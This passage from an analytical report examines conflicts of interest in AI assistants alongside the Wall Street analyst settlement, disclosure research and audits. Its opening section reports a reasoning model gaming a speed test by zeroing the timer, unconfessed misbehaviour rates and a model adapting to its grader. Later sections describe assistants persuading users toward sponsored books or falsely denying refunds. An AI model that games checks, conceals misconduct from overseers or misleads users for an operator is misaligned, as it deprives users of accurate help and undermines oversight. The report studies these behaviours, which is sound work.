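A developer could remove every ad and commercial instruction and still have a model that misleads people, if training rewarded it for doing so. One approach is to reward honesty separately from success at the task. OpenAI researchers tried this with GPT-5 Thinking, one of the company's reasoning models, as Joglekar, Chen and colleagues describe in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (December 2025). Training works as follows:

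1. The model answers a request, and a grader scores the answer in the usual way.
2. The model then receives a request for a "confession", a report on whether its answer followed the letter and spirit of its instructions and policies.
3. A judge scores the confession only for honesty.
4. That score is the reward for the confession. It neither raises nor lowers the reward for the answer.

To see why the last step matters, suppose a flawed grader gives an assistant 10 points for lying to avoid a refund and 4 points for telling the truth. An honest confession earns another 5 points, and a dishonest one earns none. A model that lies and admits it gets 15 points, and it could not get more by hiding the lie. If admitting the lie canceled the 10 points, the model would get 5 points for lying and confessing, 9 for being honest throughout, and 15 for lying and hiding it if the judge believed its false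 confession.

The same example shows the method's main limitation. With separate rewards, lying and then confessing scores 15 points and honesty scores only 9, so the training still favours the lie. The customer hears the false answer and may never see the confession. Confessions therefore serve more as another private record, which an operator could use to stop or correct an answer, than as a way to separate the answer from the goal.

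Joglekar and colleagues tested the model in situations designed to provoke misbehaviour. In one, it had to produce code that ran impossibly fast. It cheated by setting the timer to zero, then reported this in its confession. Averaged across the tests, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases, including those in which it behaved well. If it had misbehaved in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess about 22% of its misbehaviour. Training improved the honesty of the confessions only modestly. Many of the failures to confess seem to have occurred because the model did not recognise that it had broken an instruction.

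The method relies on an honest confession being the easiest way to get a high score from the judge. If the judge cannot check the refund policy, a model might score just as well by admitting to a trivial fault and leaving out the lie. The separation may also be incomplete, because rewarding the confession changes the same network that writes the answers. That could make the answers more honest, or it could train the model to mislead in ways it does not classify as misconduct.

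Developers could undo the separation by discarding versions of a model that confess too often, just as they can select for reasoning traces without admissions. The model's beliefs may matter too. Højmark and colleagues found that a late version of o3 adapted its behaviour to claims about its grader in documents. A model that learns from its training data that companies act on confessions might treat confessing as if it were penalized, even if no confession has ever reduced its reward.

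Finally, a confession reports whether the answer followed instructions, including an operator's instruction to favour a sponsor. The model would have a breach to report only if the developer's own policies required it to be honest with users and it identified the recommendation as violating them.

### A duty of loyalty

Some scholars would put a legal or moral duty on the companies. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that developers of assistants that people use over long periods resemble trustees. These developers have discretion over matters important to users, who cannot check how the system works and come to rely on it. In this view, a developer that designs an assistant to present itself as acting for the user has undertaken to act for the user. The developer therefore owes the user loyalty and must not put its own interests above the user's.

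A trustee who invests a client's money in a business from which the trustee profits has breached this duty even if the investment does well. On Lange's account, a developer likewise breaches it by letting its interest in keeping users engaged shape the assistant at their expense, whether or not anyone is harmed. The developer must eliminate such a conflict if it can. If it can't, it must keep the conflict from affecting its decisions, and if that fails too, it must stop the activity.

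Lange would neutralise the conflict by separating the teams responsible for engagement from those that design training and evaluation. Independent reviewers would also check the training against users' interests, and the company would record the reasons for its decisions and who was responsible for them. Anthropic's pledge to keep Claude free of ads comes closer to eliminating a conflict, but only the one created by advertising, since a company that sells subscriptions still gains from keeping its users.

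Lange doubts that the measures used in finance will work as well for AI assistants. A financial adviser's commission is distinct from the advice, so a firm can change one without the other. An assistant's answers come from training that may itself reward engagement, and developers struggle to separate what helps users from what brings them back. A user's high rating could reflect either. Lange concludes that if developers cannot separate the two, they must stop the conflicted activity.

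Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) propose a narrower legal duty in *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief. It would apply to developers and deployers when an AI agent acts on a user's behalf, such as by booking a hotel, and only within the task the user delegated. They would start with healthcare and finance, where the law already imposes similar duties. Companies would have to disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, and could not steer users towards partners in ways that materially undermine the users' interests. They would also need users' consent to use their data for other purposes and for certain high-stakes actions.

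The duty would fall on the companies because software is not a legal person and has no money to pay damages. Genasci Smith and colleagues think courts are unlikely to impose it without legislation. In June 2026, Senator Mark Warner proposed a draft bill that would forbid agents from acting in ways that benefit the agent service to the user's detriment, but it was still a discussion draft in August.

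Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 to treating digital platforms as fiduciaries. They argued that a platform that makes its money by exploiting users' attention has a built-in conflict of interest, that regulators would struggle to enforce loyalty across millions of users, and that the reassuring label might discourage stronger measures. Lange responds by limiting the duty to relationships where users rely on an assistant over time, and by presenting it as an addition to regulation and competition policy. This makes the label less likely to discourage stronger measures but does little for enforcement. Genasci Smith and colleagues acknowledge that users usually cannot see a breach and that each may lose too little to sue, so they also want companies to report serious incidents to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer regulator.

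It can also be unclear whom an assistant is working for. A shopper does not expect a store's sales agent to recommend a rival, and an agent required to do so could no longer do its job. The Stanford proposal avoids this problem by covering only agents with authority to act for the user. Lange's test depends more on how the assistant presents itself, so a sales agent that poses as the shopper's trusted adviser could fall under the duty.

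### Which of the banks' rules carry over

Several of the settlement's terms have a workable equivalent for AI assistants.

| Rule for the banks | Equivalent for an assistant | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Separate premises and reporting lines | Separate systems and teams for ads and answers | Well, but outsiders mostly have to trust the company's account |
| No link between pay and banking revenue | No sales or engagement figures in the training reward | Only partly, because users' ratings can reflect the same goals |
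| No influence by bankers on coverage | No influence by sponsors on the questions asked or options considered | Well, and auditors can check the questions in transcripts |
| Chaperones for conversations with bankers | A complete record of operators' instructions for reviewers to read | Potentially better than at banks, where people could talk unrecorded |

The banks' separation also relied on analysts being able to form an opinion without knowing what a banker wanted. An assistant with a commercial instruction in its prompt can't do this, because it reads the instruction along with the user's question. A developer can restore some of the separation by using one copy of the model to assess the case from the policy and the customer's record, without seeing the operator's goal, and a second copy to talk to the customer.

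The second copy could still misreport what the first concluded, so the customer should receive the first copy's assessment unaltered. In KnownLieBench, models that were asked a neutral question nearly always identified correctly what the customer was owed. If customers had seen those answers, they would have found it much easier to spot the false claims that followed. A company that wants to avoid refunds has little reason to adopt this design voluntarily.

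Two copies of a model also share whatever they learned in training, so if they learned to side with companies, hiding the operator's instructions from one copy will not make its assessment independent. At the settlement banks, analysts hired after the reforms showed no bias towards clients. The closest equivalent to hiring new analysts would be to have another developer's model make the assessment, although the two developers may have used similar training data and rewards.

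## Does disclosing the conflict protect the listener?

Disclosure leaves a conflict of interest in place and relies on the listener to allow for it. Large investors were already discounting analysts' ratings before regulators required formal warnings, while small investors tended to take them at face value. In an experiment with AI shopping assistants, labels and an advance warning barely reduced how often people chose promoted books.

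Regulators rely on disclosure anyway. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, in *The Limits of Transparency*, describe it as the one constant across otherwise very different policies on conflicts of interest. Disclosure costs little, and the business with the conflict can carry on much as before.

### What banks had to tell investors

The SEC's *Addendum A* required Citigroup to warn readers on the first page of each research report that it did or sought business with the companies it covered and therefore "may have a conflict of interest that could affect the objectivity of this report". The warning's type could be no smaller than the report's main text. The first page also had to advise investors to treat the report as only one factor in their decision and, for many companies, explain how customers could get free independent research.

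NASD's rules required each firm to publish the percentage of companies it rated "buy", "hold" and "sell", and the percentage in each group that were recent banking clients. Suppose a bank covers 100 companies, 30 of which are clients, and rates 60 of the 100 "buy", 30 "hold" and 10 "sell". Clients make up 40% of the "buys", 20% of the "holds" and none of the "sells". A reader can work out that the bank rates 24 of its 30 clients "buy" (80%), but only 36 of the other 70 companies (51%). This shows that the bank rates clients more favourably, but not whether its analysts believed any particular rating.

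Regulation AC, which took effect in April 2003, requires the analyst mainly responsible for a report to certify that it accurately reflects their personal views (SEC, *Regulation Analyst Certification*, 2003). The analyst must also either certify that no part of their pay relates to the specific recommendations, or disclose the source, amount and purpose of any pay that does and warn that it may have influenced the report. If the analyst cannot certify the views, the firm may not distribute the report. Analysts must make similar statements every quarter about their public appearances.

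A notice of banking ties is true whether or not the analyst believes the rating, but in the certificate the analyst states that they do believe it. An analyst who publishes an insincere "buy" therefore also makes a false statement about their own beliefs, and can no longer defend the rating as merely the firm's opinion. The SEC added that the certificate could also be false if the rating contradicts the report's own analysis.

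Investors cannot check a certificate, so it gives them little help in deciding which ratings to trust. It may still protect them by deterring analysts from misstating their views, even if nobody reads it, but only if investigators sometimes find out what an analyst really thought. Lofchie's *SEC Sanctions Research Analyst for Reg AC Certification Violation* describes an analyst who kept a "buy" rating on a company while writing in private that it deserved a downgrade. The SEC fined the analyst $100,000 and suspended them for a year. The analyst neither admitted nor denied the findings.

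The SEC brought that case about 13 years after it adopted the regulation, and a search of Compliance Week's website found no earlier mention of the rule. Such cases may be rare because few analysts sign false certificates, or because investigators seldom catch those who do. According to the SEC, the analyst wanted to stay on good terms with the company's managers, a motive that a notice about investment banking would not have revealed to investors.

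### Who discounts a conflicted rating?

In *Are small investors naive about incentives?*, Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007) examined how investors traded after analysts published ratings. They again assumed that large trades came from institutions and small trades from individuals.

| Rating | Large traders | Small traders |
|---|---|---|
| Strong buy | Bought | Bought |
| Buy | No unusual trading | Bought |
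| Hold | Sold | No unusual trading |

Large traders behaved as if most ratings were one step too high, while small traders followed them literally. In an earlier version of the research, *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?*, Malmendier and Shanthikumar reported that large traders discounted favourable ratings more heavily when they came from affiliated analysts. Small traders did not make this distinction, and their trades earned below-normal returns.

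Agrawal and Chen reached a more reassuring conclusion. They studied about 110,000 ratings by 4,089 analysts between 1994 and 2003, and measured conflicts by the shares of each employer's revenue from investment banking and trading commissions. Companies may hire banks whose analysts already favour them, but this measure avoids that problem because one analyst can hardly change the employer's revenue shares. Analysts at firms with larger conflicts gave more favourable ratings, and banking conflicts had the largest effect during the late-1990s boom.

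If investors take conflicts of interest into account, an upgrade from a heavily conflicted firm should raise the share price less than an upgrade from a firm with little at stake. A downgrade from the conflicted firm should lower the price more, because an analyst who criticises a company despite pressure to praise it is easier to believe. If investors are naive, the size of the conflict should not affect the initial price reaction, but the stocks that conflicted analysts favour should do worse over the following year.

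Agrawal and Chen found the pattern they expected if investors see through conflicts. The more conflicted the firm, the less its upgrades raised prices and the more its downgrades lowered them. Trading volumes also fit this pattern, and the stocks' performance over the next year had no systematic relation to the size of the conflict. Investors discounted conflicted ratings even during the boom.

Both studies can be right about how investors behave, because share prices depend on the investors with the most money to trade. Suppose a stock is worth $20, and a "buy" rating persuades small investors that it is worth $24. Large investors know better and sell to them. If the large investors have plenty of shares to sell, the price stays close to $20, even though every small investor believed the rating. The small investors then pay about the right price because the large investors were sceptical.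 If the large investors run out of shares and find it costly to bet against the stock, the price may reach $23, and small investors lose $3 a share when it falls back.

The results on returns are harder to reconcile. Agrawal and Chen compared ratings from more and less conflicted firms, so they would have found no difference if small investors did equally badly after following either. Their averages could also hide large losses in a few stocks, such as those in the settlement cases.

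An AI assistant's users have no shared market price to protect them. If an assistant wrongly tells a customer that no refund is available, other customers' scepticism does not help that customer get the money.

Most of the data in both studies come from before the new notices, so large investors had learned to discount ratings without them. To do much good, the notices had to reach small investors. Birru and colleagues provide some evidence on this in *Who Benefits from Analyst "Top Picks"?*, a study of 3,563 stocks that analysts at 113 brokerages named as their best ideas between 1999 and 2016. Analysts came to use the "top pick" label widely after many firms adopted three-point rating scales.

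Analysts' top picks were more likely than their ordinary "buys" to be stocks of banking clients, but they were also better investments. Commercial motives were more likely to have influenced the bad top picks than the good ones. Institutional investors distinguished the good picks from the bad, but retail investors did not, even though most of the period studied came after the new disclosure rules.

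Retail investors may have lacked information rather than scepticism. Sinan Gokkaya, one of Birru's colleagues, told Institutional Investor that institutions pay for research and can talk to the analysts, whereas retail investors get only the published report. The first-page notice could not make up for that, because Citigroup had to print the same warning on every report and readers could not use it to tell a sincere recommendation from an insincere one. A reader who took the warning seriously could only discount all of the bank's research equally, including the good advice.

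### What disclosure does to the adviser

Disclosing a conflict may also change how advisers behave. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested this with jars of coins, and Cain's dissertation of the same name gives the full results. The experiment randomly assigned 147 students to be advisers or estimators. Advisers examined each of six jars closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators received an adviser's suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from a few feet away, and guessed its value. They earned more for closer guesses.

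In one group, advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. In the other two, they earned more the further the estimator's guess exceeded the true value. In one of those two groups, a note in bold type under the suggestion disclosed how the adviser earned money. Advisers in every group then privately wrote down their own best estimate, with a bonus for accuracy, so the researchers could compare it with the public suggestion. The jars held $18.16 on average.

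| Average | No conflict | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Advisers exaggerated their private estimates by about $3.30 when their conflict was undisclosed and by about $7.10 when it was disclosed. After a disclosure, estimators' guesses were about $2.50 further from the advice on average, but the advice had risen by $4. They ended up making larger errors and earning less, although the difference in earnings just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

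Cain and colleagues propose two reasons why disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers may exaggerate more because they expect listeners to discount what they hear. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which the researchers call moral licensing. Disclosure is meant to reduce what advisers gain from misreporting, but if moral licensing occurs, disclosure also reduces the guilt that discourages them from lying.

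The coin experiment had a flaw: participants tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth than honest advice, and an estimator who sensibly discounted it could end up further away. Cain ran a second experiment in which 261 people took part and estimators guessed the sale prices of four local houses. Each estimator kept the same adviser for all four rounds, and advisers had to write out the disclosure by hand. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with a conflict suggested an average of $236,137 when they did not disclose it and $255,394 when they did. Estimators discounted disclosed conflicts significantly, which tended to make their estimates more accurate, but disclosure had a similar overall effect on earnings to the one in the coin experiment.

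People may correct too little because they find it hard to disregard a number once they have seen it. In another of Cain's experiments, 112 students estimated figures such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some read that the person who suggested it wanted them to answer too high, and others read that the person wanted them to answer too low. A third group read that the suggestion was random. A fourth read a vague notice, modelled on those common in business, that its source "may have been trying" to influence them. The suggestions strongly affected the students' answers, and none of the warnings made a significant difference.

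### Do the results hold up?

Other researchers have confirmed the effect on advisers more clearly than the effect on listeners. In *Understanding the (perverse) effects of disclosing conflicts of interest*, Sah (2019) directly repeated a later version of the experiment. Advisers again gave more biased advice when they disclosed the conflict. But Sah found little or no sign that disclosure made listeners' estimates higher or less accurate, or made listeners discount the advice more.

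Ismayilov and Potters (2013), in *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*, found that advisers gave deceptive advice equally often with and without disclosure, and that listeners were equally mistrustful. Advisers did not think deception was more acceptable after a disclosure, which counts against moral licensing. They also did not expect listeners to react strongly to it, so they had little reason to exaggerate to compensate.

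Professional norms may explain some of the disagreement. In *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (2019), Sah found that disclosure made advisers more conscious of what they thought their role required. It therefore reduced bias where the norm was to put clients first and increased it where the norm was self-interest. The same disclosure could have different effects at a bank that rewards accurate research and at one that expects analysts to win deals.

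Unlike analysts, advisers in the coin experiment had no reputation to lose. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy, 2020) added one by having investors rate advisers from one to five stars and showing them each adviser's average before they picked one. Investors then had to choose between two jars of coins that only the advisers could see. An adviser earned 75 cents whenever an investor picked them, and another 50 cents if the investor chose jar A. Without disclosure, the study found no systematic bias towards jar A. When investors learned about the 50 cents, advisers overstated jar A's value, and investors could not fully correct for it.

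That result suggests that disclosure can weaken a restraint that was working. But only 72 people took part, in six sessions, and the experts never saw their own ratings. Stronger consequences for advisers may outweigh the effect. According to Deck and Tracy, *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions* (Church and Kuang, 2009) found that outcomes improved when listeners could directly punish advisers.

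Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that experiments in which disclosure helps often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Their main concern is doctors, who may be biased without knowing it. A patient who sees no sign of dishonesty has little reason to discount the advice. Some analysts did misreport on purpose, but their readers could not see that. A notice that a bank "may have a conflict" is a much weaker warning than learning that its analyst has privately called the stock junk.

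Field evidence also suggests that people can learn about a conflict without acting on it. *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest* (Rose, Sah and Robertson, 2021) describes an experiment with 1,903 hospital patients, some of whom received written notices about their doctors' financial ties to industry. The notices made patients more aware of the ties but did not affect whether they kept their appointments or how much they trusted their doctors.

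Experts may not know how to use a disclosure either. Leslie John, who studied how scientific reviewers respond to authors' conflicts of interest, told Carnegie Mellon University that most reviewers strongly believed they could correct for a conflict. Yet even experienced reviewers usually could not describe an effective way to do it.

Disclosure can sometimes work by discouraging the conflict itself. Deck and Tracy cite research on US laws that made drug companies' payments to doctors public. In states with such laws, payments rose for doctors who had been receiving more than $100 but fell for those receiving less, apparently because publicity deterred the doctors with the least to gain.

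### Labels on an AI assistant's recommendations

Salvi and colleagues tested disclosure with AI assistants in January and February 2026. They recruited 2,012 people in the United States who regularly read e-books and asked each to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. The software randomly selected a fifth of the books each person saw to be sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

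Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The rest talked to one of four versions of an assistant, which ran on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. One version listed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. The other three had instructions to persuade people to choose sponsored books. One of these three labelled those books "Sponsored", and its users read beforehand that the chatbot would promote some products. Another had instructions to hide its intent.

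| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Persuading assistant | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuading assistant with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuading assistant that hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Talking to a chatbot made little difference by itself, but when the chatbot tried to persuade people, the share who chose a sponsored book more than doubled. The five models did not differ significantly from one another.

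The warning and labels reduced the share from 61.2% to 55.5%. If that estimate is right, they removed about a seventh of the increase above chance. But after allowing for the number of comparisons in the study, the true effect could be anywhere from a 15-point reduction to a 4-point increase. Salvi and colleagues designed the experiment to detect differences of about 10 points, so they could have missed a smaller benefit. They also tested the labelled assistant about two weeks after the unlabelled one, with different participants, which makes the comparison slightly less reliable than one within a single study.

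To measure detection, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Each participant's score was the share of the books they named that were actually sponsored, or zero if they had noticed no bias. Only 22.3% of those who talked to the unlabelled persuading assistant noticed any bias. Those who did were usually right about which books it was promoting, scoring 80.1% on average.

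The low score with labels is more surprising, because participants only had to read the labels to identify the sponsored books. Many probably saw the labels but did not connect them with the chatbot's advice. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people took "Sponsored" as a fact about the book and did not realise that the chatbot was promoting it.

Participants' later choices support this explanation. They could keep their book or take $1, and they chose again after the researchers explained the experiment and identified the sponsored books. The share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in all three groups with a persuading assistant. It fell just as much among people who had already seen the warning and labels, so they evidently learned something from the researchers that they had not absorbed before.

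The assistant persuaded mostly by slanting its descriptions, and rarely gave demonstrably false praise. It wrote about 67 more words on each sponsored book than on each of the others, and often added caveats to the others or described them flatly. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the assistant had played down the alternatives. Labeling a book as sponsored does not correct an unfairly dull description of the alternatives.

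Unlike the advisers in the coin experiment, the models did not persuade harder when their users had a warning. They used nearly the same techniques with and without labels, except that they sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. In KnownLieBench, customers' trust also had almost no effect on how often models made false claims. An AI assistant may therefore be less likely than a person to respond to disclosure by misleading people more. But training a model on sales could change that, because it would reward any tactic that still sold to people who had seen the label.

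Choosing a free book is also a poor test of how people protect themselves when they have something to lose. Depending on the condition, only 30–39% of participants initially kept their book when they could have $1 instead, so most of them cared little about their choice. The software picked the sponsored books at random, so they were no worse on average than the others. People might pay more attention to a label on a loan or a medical treatment, but they might also rely more on the assistant because those choices are harder to judge. The experiment covered a single session, and people who use an assistant for months may become more trusting or more suspicious.

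The experiment also did not involve a direct question with a correct answer. A customer who reads that an assistant "may favour the company" and then hears that a refund is unavailable still has to find out whether that is true. In KnownLieBench, distrustful simulated customers caught most false claims, but they had instructions to check the policy. A warning may protect people better if it links to the policy than if it only tells them to be careful.

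### Notices that might work better

*The burden of disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) reports six experiments showing that disclosure could lower people's trust in advice and still increase the pressure to follow it, because refusing felt like denying the adviser a benefit. The pressure eased when the disclosure came from an outside source rather than the adviser, or when people could decide in private or change their minds later. People may feel less obliged to please a chatbot, but an online shop that uses one could still easily give them time to reconsider.

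Short labels can even add to an adviser's authority. *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue* (Sah, Malaviya and Thompson, 2018) reports that blog readers who did not stop to think about a brief, conspicuous notice could take it as a sign of expertise. A warning that readers take seriously, however, can harm honest advisers. *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice* (Sah and Feiler, 2020) describes a "disclosure penalty", in which people trust an adviser less after a required disclosure even though the advice is good.

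A published track record avoids some of these problems because it shows how good the advice has been. *Addendum A* required the settlement banks to post their analysts' ratings, price targets and earnings forecasts online within 90 days of the end of each quarter, in a form anyone could download. A newspaper or website could then analyse the data for small investors. Professional investors already respond to track records. Birru and colleagues found that share prices reacted less to an analyst's rating changes in the year after a bad top pick, and that analysts with bad top picks were more likely to move to a lower-ranked brokerage.

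One analyst's record can take years to become informative. Suppose honest analysts' ratings are right 60% of the time, conflicted analysts' ratings are right 45% of the time, and each analyst publishes 20 ratings a year. An honest analyst would average 12 right a year, but a conflicted one would match or beat that score by luck about one year in eight. An AI assistant may answer thousands of similar questions in a day. With 2,000 answers, chance would usually move its score by only about a percentage point, so even a small bias would show up quickly.

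A useful record for a shopping assistant would compare how often it recommends sponsored products with and without an instruction to promote them. To take the book experiment as a rough example, a notice could tell users that 61% of people chose a sponsored book with this assistant, compared with 27% when it described every book neutrally. Unlike the word "Sponsored", those figures show how strongly the assistant influences people. The experiment didn't test whether users would act on them, and a company that compiles its own record can choose questions that make its assistant look good.

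A second opinion gives people something to compare the advice with. Deck and Tracy report that in the follow-up experiments in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), listeners did discount a conflicted adviser when they also heard from one they knew had no conflict. Robertson (2011) also found that access to an unbiased adviser did more than anything else to improve ordinary people's decisions. Robertson adds that people are poor judges of when they need a second opinion, and so suggests making second opinions compulsory or subsidising them. The settlement required banks to offer customers free independent research, but only customers who asked for it received it. An AI shopping service could automatically show a recommendation from a second model that had not seen the sponsor's instructions.

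Software could also read the notices. An assistant's reply could carry a standard tag that identified the sponsor, the commission and any instruction to promote the sponsor's products. A browser or the user's own AI agent could then look up alternatives or ask for a neutral comparison, much as large investors discount analysts' ratings themselves. Users would not have to correct for the bias on their own, which most people do badly. The tag would not help if the operator left the instruction out of it or if the user had no such software.

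Regulation AC could be adapted to deter that omission. When a firm's quantitative model, rather than a particular analyst, produces a research report, the firm may certify that the report accurately reflects the model and that the firm's pay does not depend on the recommendation. The operator of an AI assistant could similarly certify that the assistant has no instruction to favour a sponsor or discourage valid refunds. Customers would not need to understand the certificate or adjust for a conflict of interest. If the system prompt contained such an instruction, it would prove that the operator had signed a false statement.

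## Did audits and penalties deter misreporting?

The settlement's audits mostly checked whether banks had followed its procedures, which is weak evidence of whether analysts believed their ratings. Its penalties may well have made banks more careful, but their effect is hard to separate from that of the firewalls. An experiment in India provides better evidence that audits can deter misreporting. It changed who chose, paid and checked pollution auditors, which cut false reports by about 80%.

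### Checks on the banks

Each of the twelve settlement banks had to hire an independent monitor. Merrill had to pay for its own, according to the SEC (2003). The monitor was to conduct a review 18 months after the court's judgment and report to regulators within another six months. Five years after the judgment, the bank had to certify that it had complied with the structural reforms in all material respects.

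The monitors typically read policies, checked documents, inspected premises and interviewed staff. GAO reviewed their reports and found that every monitor considered its bank's procedures effective but also recommended improvements. SEC staff told GAO that all the banks had certified their compliance by August 2008. The banks had also reported some breaches themselves, mostly failures to tell customers about the free independent research.

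These checks could show that a firewall existed, but an analyst behind a firewall can still publish a rating they don't believe. Each bank also knew roughly when its review would come. No published study seems to have examined whether the monitors' work changed any ratings.

Regulators examined the banks more often. From 2005 to 2010, FINRA and its predecessors carried out 791 examinations that covered the industry's research rules, and found problems in 39% of them. Most were technical faults in disclosure or supervision. FINRA referred 38 cases for formal discipline, but most were unrelated to investment banking. Some concerned analysts who had traded against their own recommendations. Another 36 examinations, an average of one per bank every two years, tested whether settlement banks were following the settlement's terms. Eight found problems, which in three cases involved the structural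 reforms.

FINRA and the SEC told GAO that the minor findings and the small number of enforcement cases showed that the reforms were working. The same results could also mean that examiners were missing problems. Examiners learned of the nine-month firewall failure mentioned earlier from the bank itself. The number of examinations that found problems with the research rules fell from 79 in 2005 to 23 in 2010, but the total number of examinations fell from 221 to 65, so the share with problems hardly changed.

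### Published records and free research

Banks had to publish their analysts' ratings and forecasts every quarter, which also let outsiders check the analysts' work. There seem to be no published figures on how many investors used these records, and no tests of whether publishing them made analysts more honest.

More is known about the independent research, for which the twelve banks paid $460 million. Each bank had to buy reports from at least three outside research firms for five years and offer them to its customers. In theory, a bank's own analysts would be less willing to inflate a rating if customers could compare it with an outsider's. An independent consultant at each bank made the final decision about which research to buy, so the bank could not choose firms that praised its clients.

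Few customers looked at the research at first. Crossing Wall Street's *The $74 Million Research That No One Wants* (2005) summarises the consultants' first reports, which covered spending up to mid-2005. Credit Suisse First Boston had spent nearly $10 million, but only 110 retail customers visited its research site in the first year. Goldman Sachs had spent $8 million, and its three sites had 408 visitors in July 2004. These figures understate the audience, because many customers got advice from brokers who had read the research. Merrill's consultant thought people were using the research extensively, despite little feedback from investors.

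Investment Executive reported that 40% of investors in an April 2005 survey for Standard & Poor's did not know about the settlement. Standard & Poor's was one of the largest suppliers of the research, so it had an interest in publicising the problem. But Time (2009) also found that the banks had generally done little to advertise the research.

The research that the settlement paid for may not have been very good either. Buslepp, Casey and Huston (2024), in *Independent analyst research*, compared it with other reports from the same firms. It appeared to be of lower quality, and it got worse in the later years, when the firms could no longer expect the funding to continue. Freedom from banking pressure removed one reason to mislead investors without giving the firms a reason to do careful work.

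Independent firms can also have conflicts of interest. In 2003 John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, told Knowledge at Wharton that such firms might avoid criticising a bank's clients for fear of losing their next contract. The consultants' control over purchases should have reduced this risk.

Most banks' duty to provide independent research ended in July 2009. Cooley's *Independent Analyst Research Fades* cites an estimate that spending on such research would then fall 24% below its 2008 level. The banks would have had more reason to keep buying the reports if customers had valued them highly.

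### What the penalties cost the banks

The headline figure of $1.4 billion overstates the punishment. According to the SEC, only $497 million was penalties, including $100 million that Merrill had already agreed to pay the states in 2002. The firms gave up another $397 million in profits, and the rest paid for research and investor education. Merrill's new payments in 2003 were $75 million for research and $25 million for education.

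Giving back the profits from misreporting is a weak deterrent by itself. Suppose a bank expects regulators to catch one in four of its misleading reports. If it only has to give back what it gained from those, it keeps three quarters of the gains on average. To make misreporting unprofitable, the total cost of getting caught would have to exceed four times the gain.

It is hard to say whether the settlement reached that level, because there seems to be no published estimate of how much banking revenue depended on misleading research. The closest comparison is for Citigroup, which paid $400 million after its Salomon unit had collected over $790 million in banking fees from the companies Grubman covered between 1999 and 2001. A bank that thought it owed all of those fees to favourable research might have concluded that the misconduct was worth the penalty.

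That comparison probably exaggerates the gain, because fees are revenue rather than profit and companies would have hired Salomon for much of this work anyway. Ljungqvist and colleagues found no sign that favourable ratings helped banks win offerings on average. If misleading research brought in a tenth of the fees, or $79 million, Citigroup paid about five times what it gained. But the $400 million also settled other charges, including that Salomon had improperly allocated shares in popular new offerings.

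Only two analysts, Blodget and Grubman, received individual sanctions in the settlement. Grubman's $15 million payment was slightly less than his average yearly earnings from 1999 to 2001. His permanent bar from the industry may have cost him more. If he could otherwise have kept earning a quarter of his former pay, he would have lost more than $15 million within four years. Other analysts could see that a bar might end their careers, but also that only two people had received one.

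Critics quoted by Knowledge at Wharton in 2003 argued that the settlement payments would deter little because they would barely affect the profits of such large firms. Larocque, Corwin and Stegemoller think the settlement raised the expected cost of biased research, since the bias nearly disappeared at the banks that regulators had punished. The critics' argument does not explain that improvement, though the stricter firewalls might. The critics also compared the payments with the banks' total profits, but a bank deciding whether to inflate a rating would compare the likely penalty with the much smaller sum that the rating could earn.

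The published emails could also have raised the cost of misconduct by helping investors sue. But investors had to show that misleading research had caused their losses, and GAO describes a case against one bank in which the judge found that the investors' lawyers had not shown this.

Some of the settlement compensation was also hard to get to investors. The first round of cheques, sent between December 2005 and March 2006, totalled $283.3 million and left about $172 million undistributed, according to the SEC's *Supplemental Distribution of Funds in the Global Research Analyst Settlement*. The court then ordered a further search for eligible customers. These difficulties did not weaken the deterrent, because the banks had already paid.

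### Later cases

From 2005 to 2010, FINRA brought ten cases over conflicts between research and banking. Five were against banks in the settlement, mostly for inadequate disclosure. The other five were against firms outside the settlement, three of which had let bankers influence analysts' pay. In 2007 the SEC also took action against a firm whose practices gave its analysts an incentive to support its banking business.

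These cases show that some firms kept linking analysts' rewards to banking after the rules prohibited it, but there are too few cases to show how common the practice was. The settlement banks had far more cases per firm, but they also did most of the country's investment banking, and examiners may have watched them more closely.

FINRA disciplined several settlement banks over the 2014 share offering planned by the retailer Toys R Us. The fines and bans of 2003 had evidently not removed the temptation to use analysts to win deals. But an analyst can break the rules on soliciting business and still believe in the company, so the case is evidence that the conflict of interest persisted, but only weak evidence that analysts misreported what they knew.

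According to Cook, regulators brought all their later research cases under their ordinary rules rather than the settlement. But GAO counted two cases between 2005 and 2010 that involved the settlement's terms, against banks that had not told customers about the independent research as the settlement required.

The Regulation AC case described earlier is closer to informed misreporting, because the analyst's private messages contradicted the published rating. In the invented example at the start, a favourable rating added $300,000 to the analyst's bonus. The SEC's $100,000 fine would not outweigh that gain even if detection were certain, so the one-year suspension would have to provide most of the deterrent.

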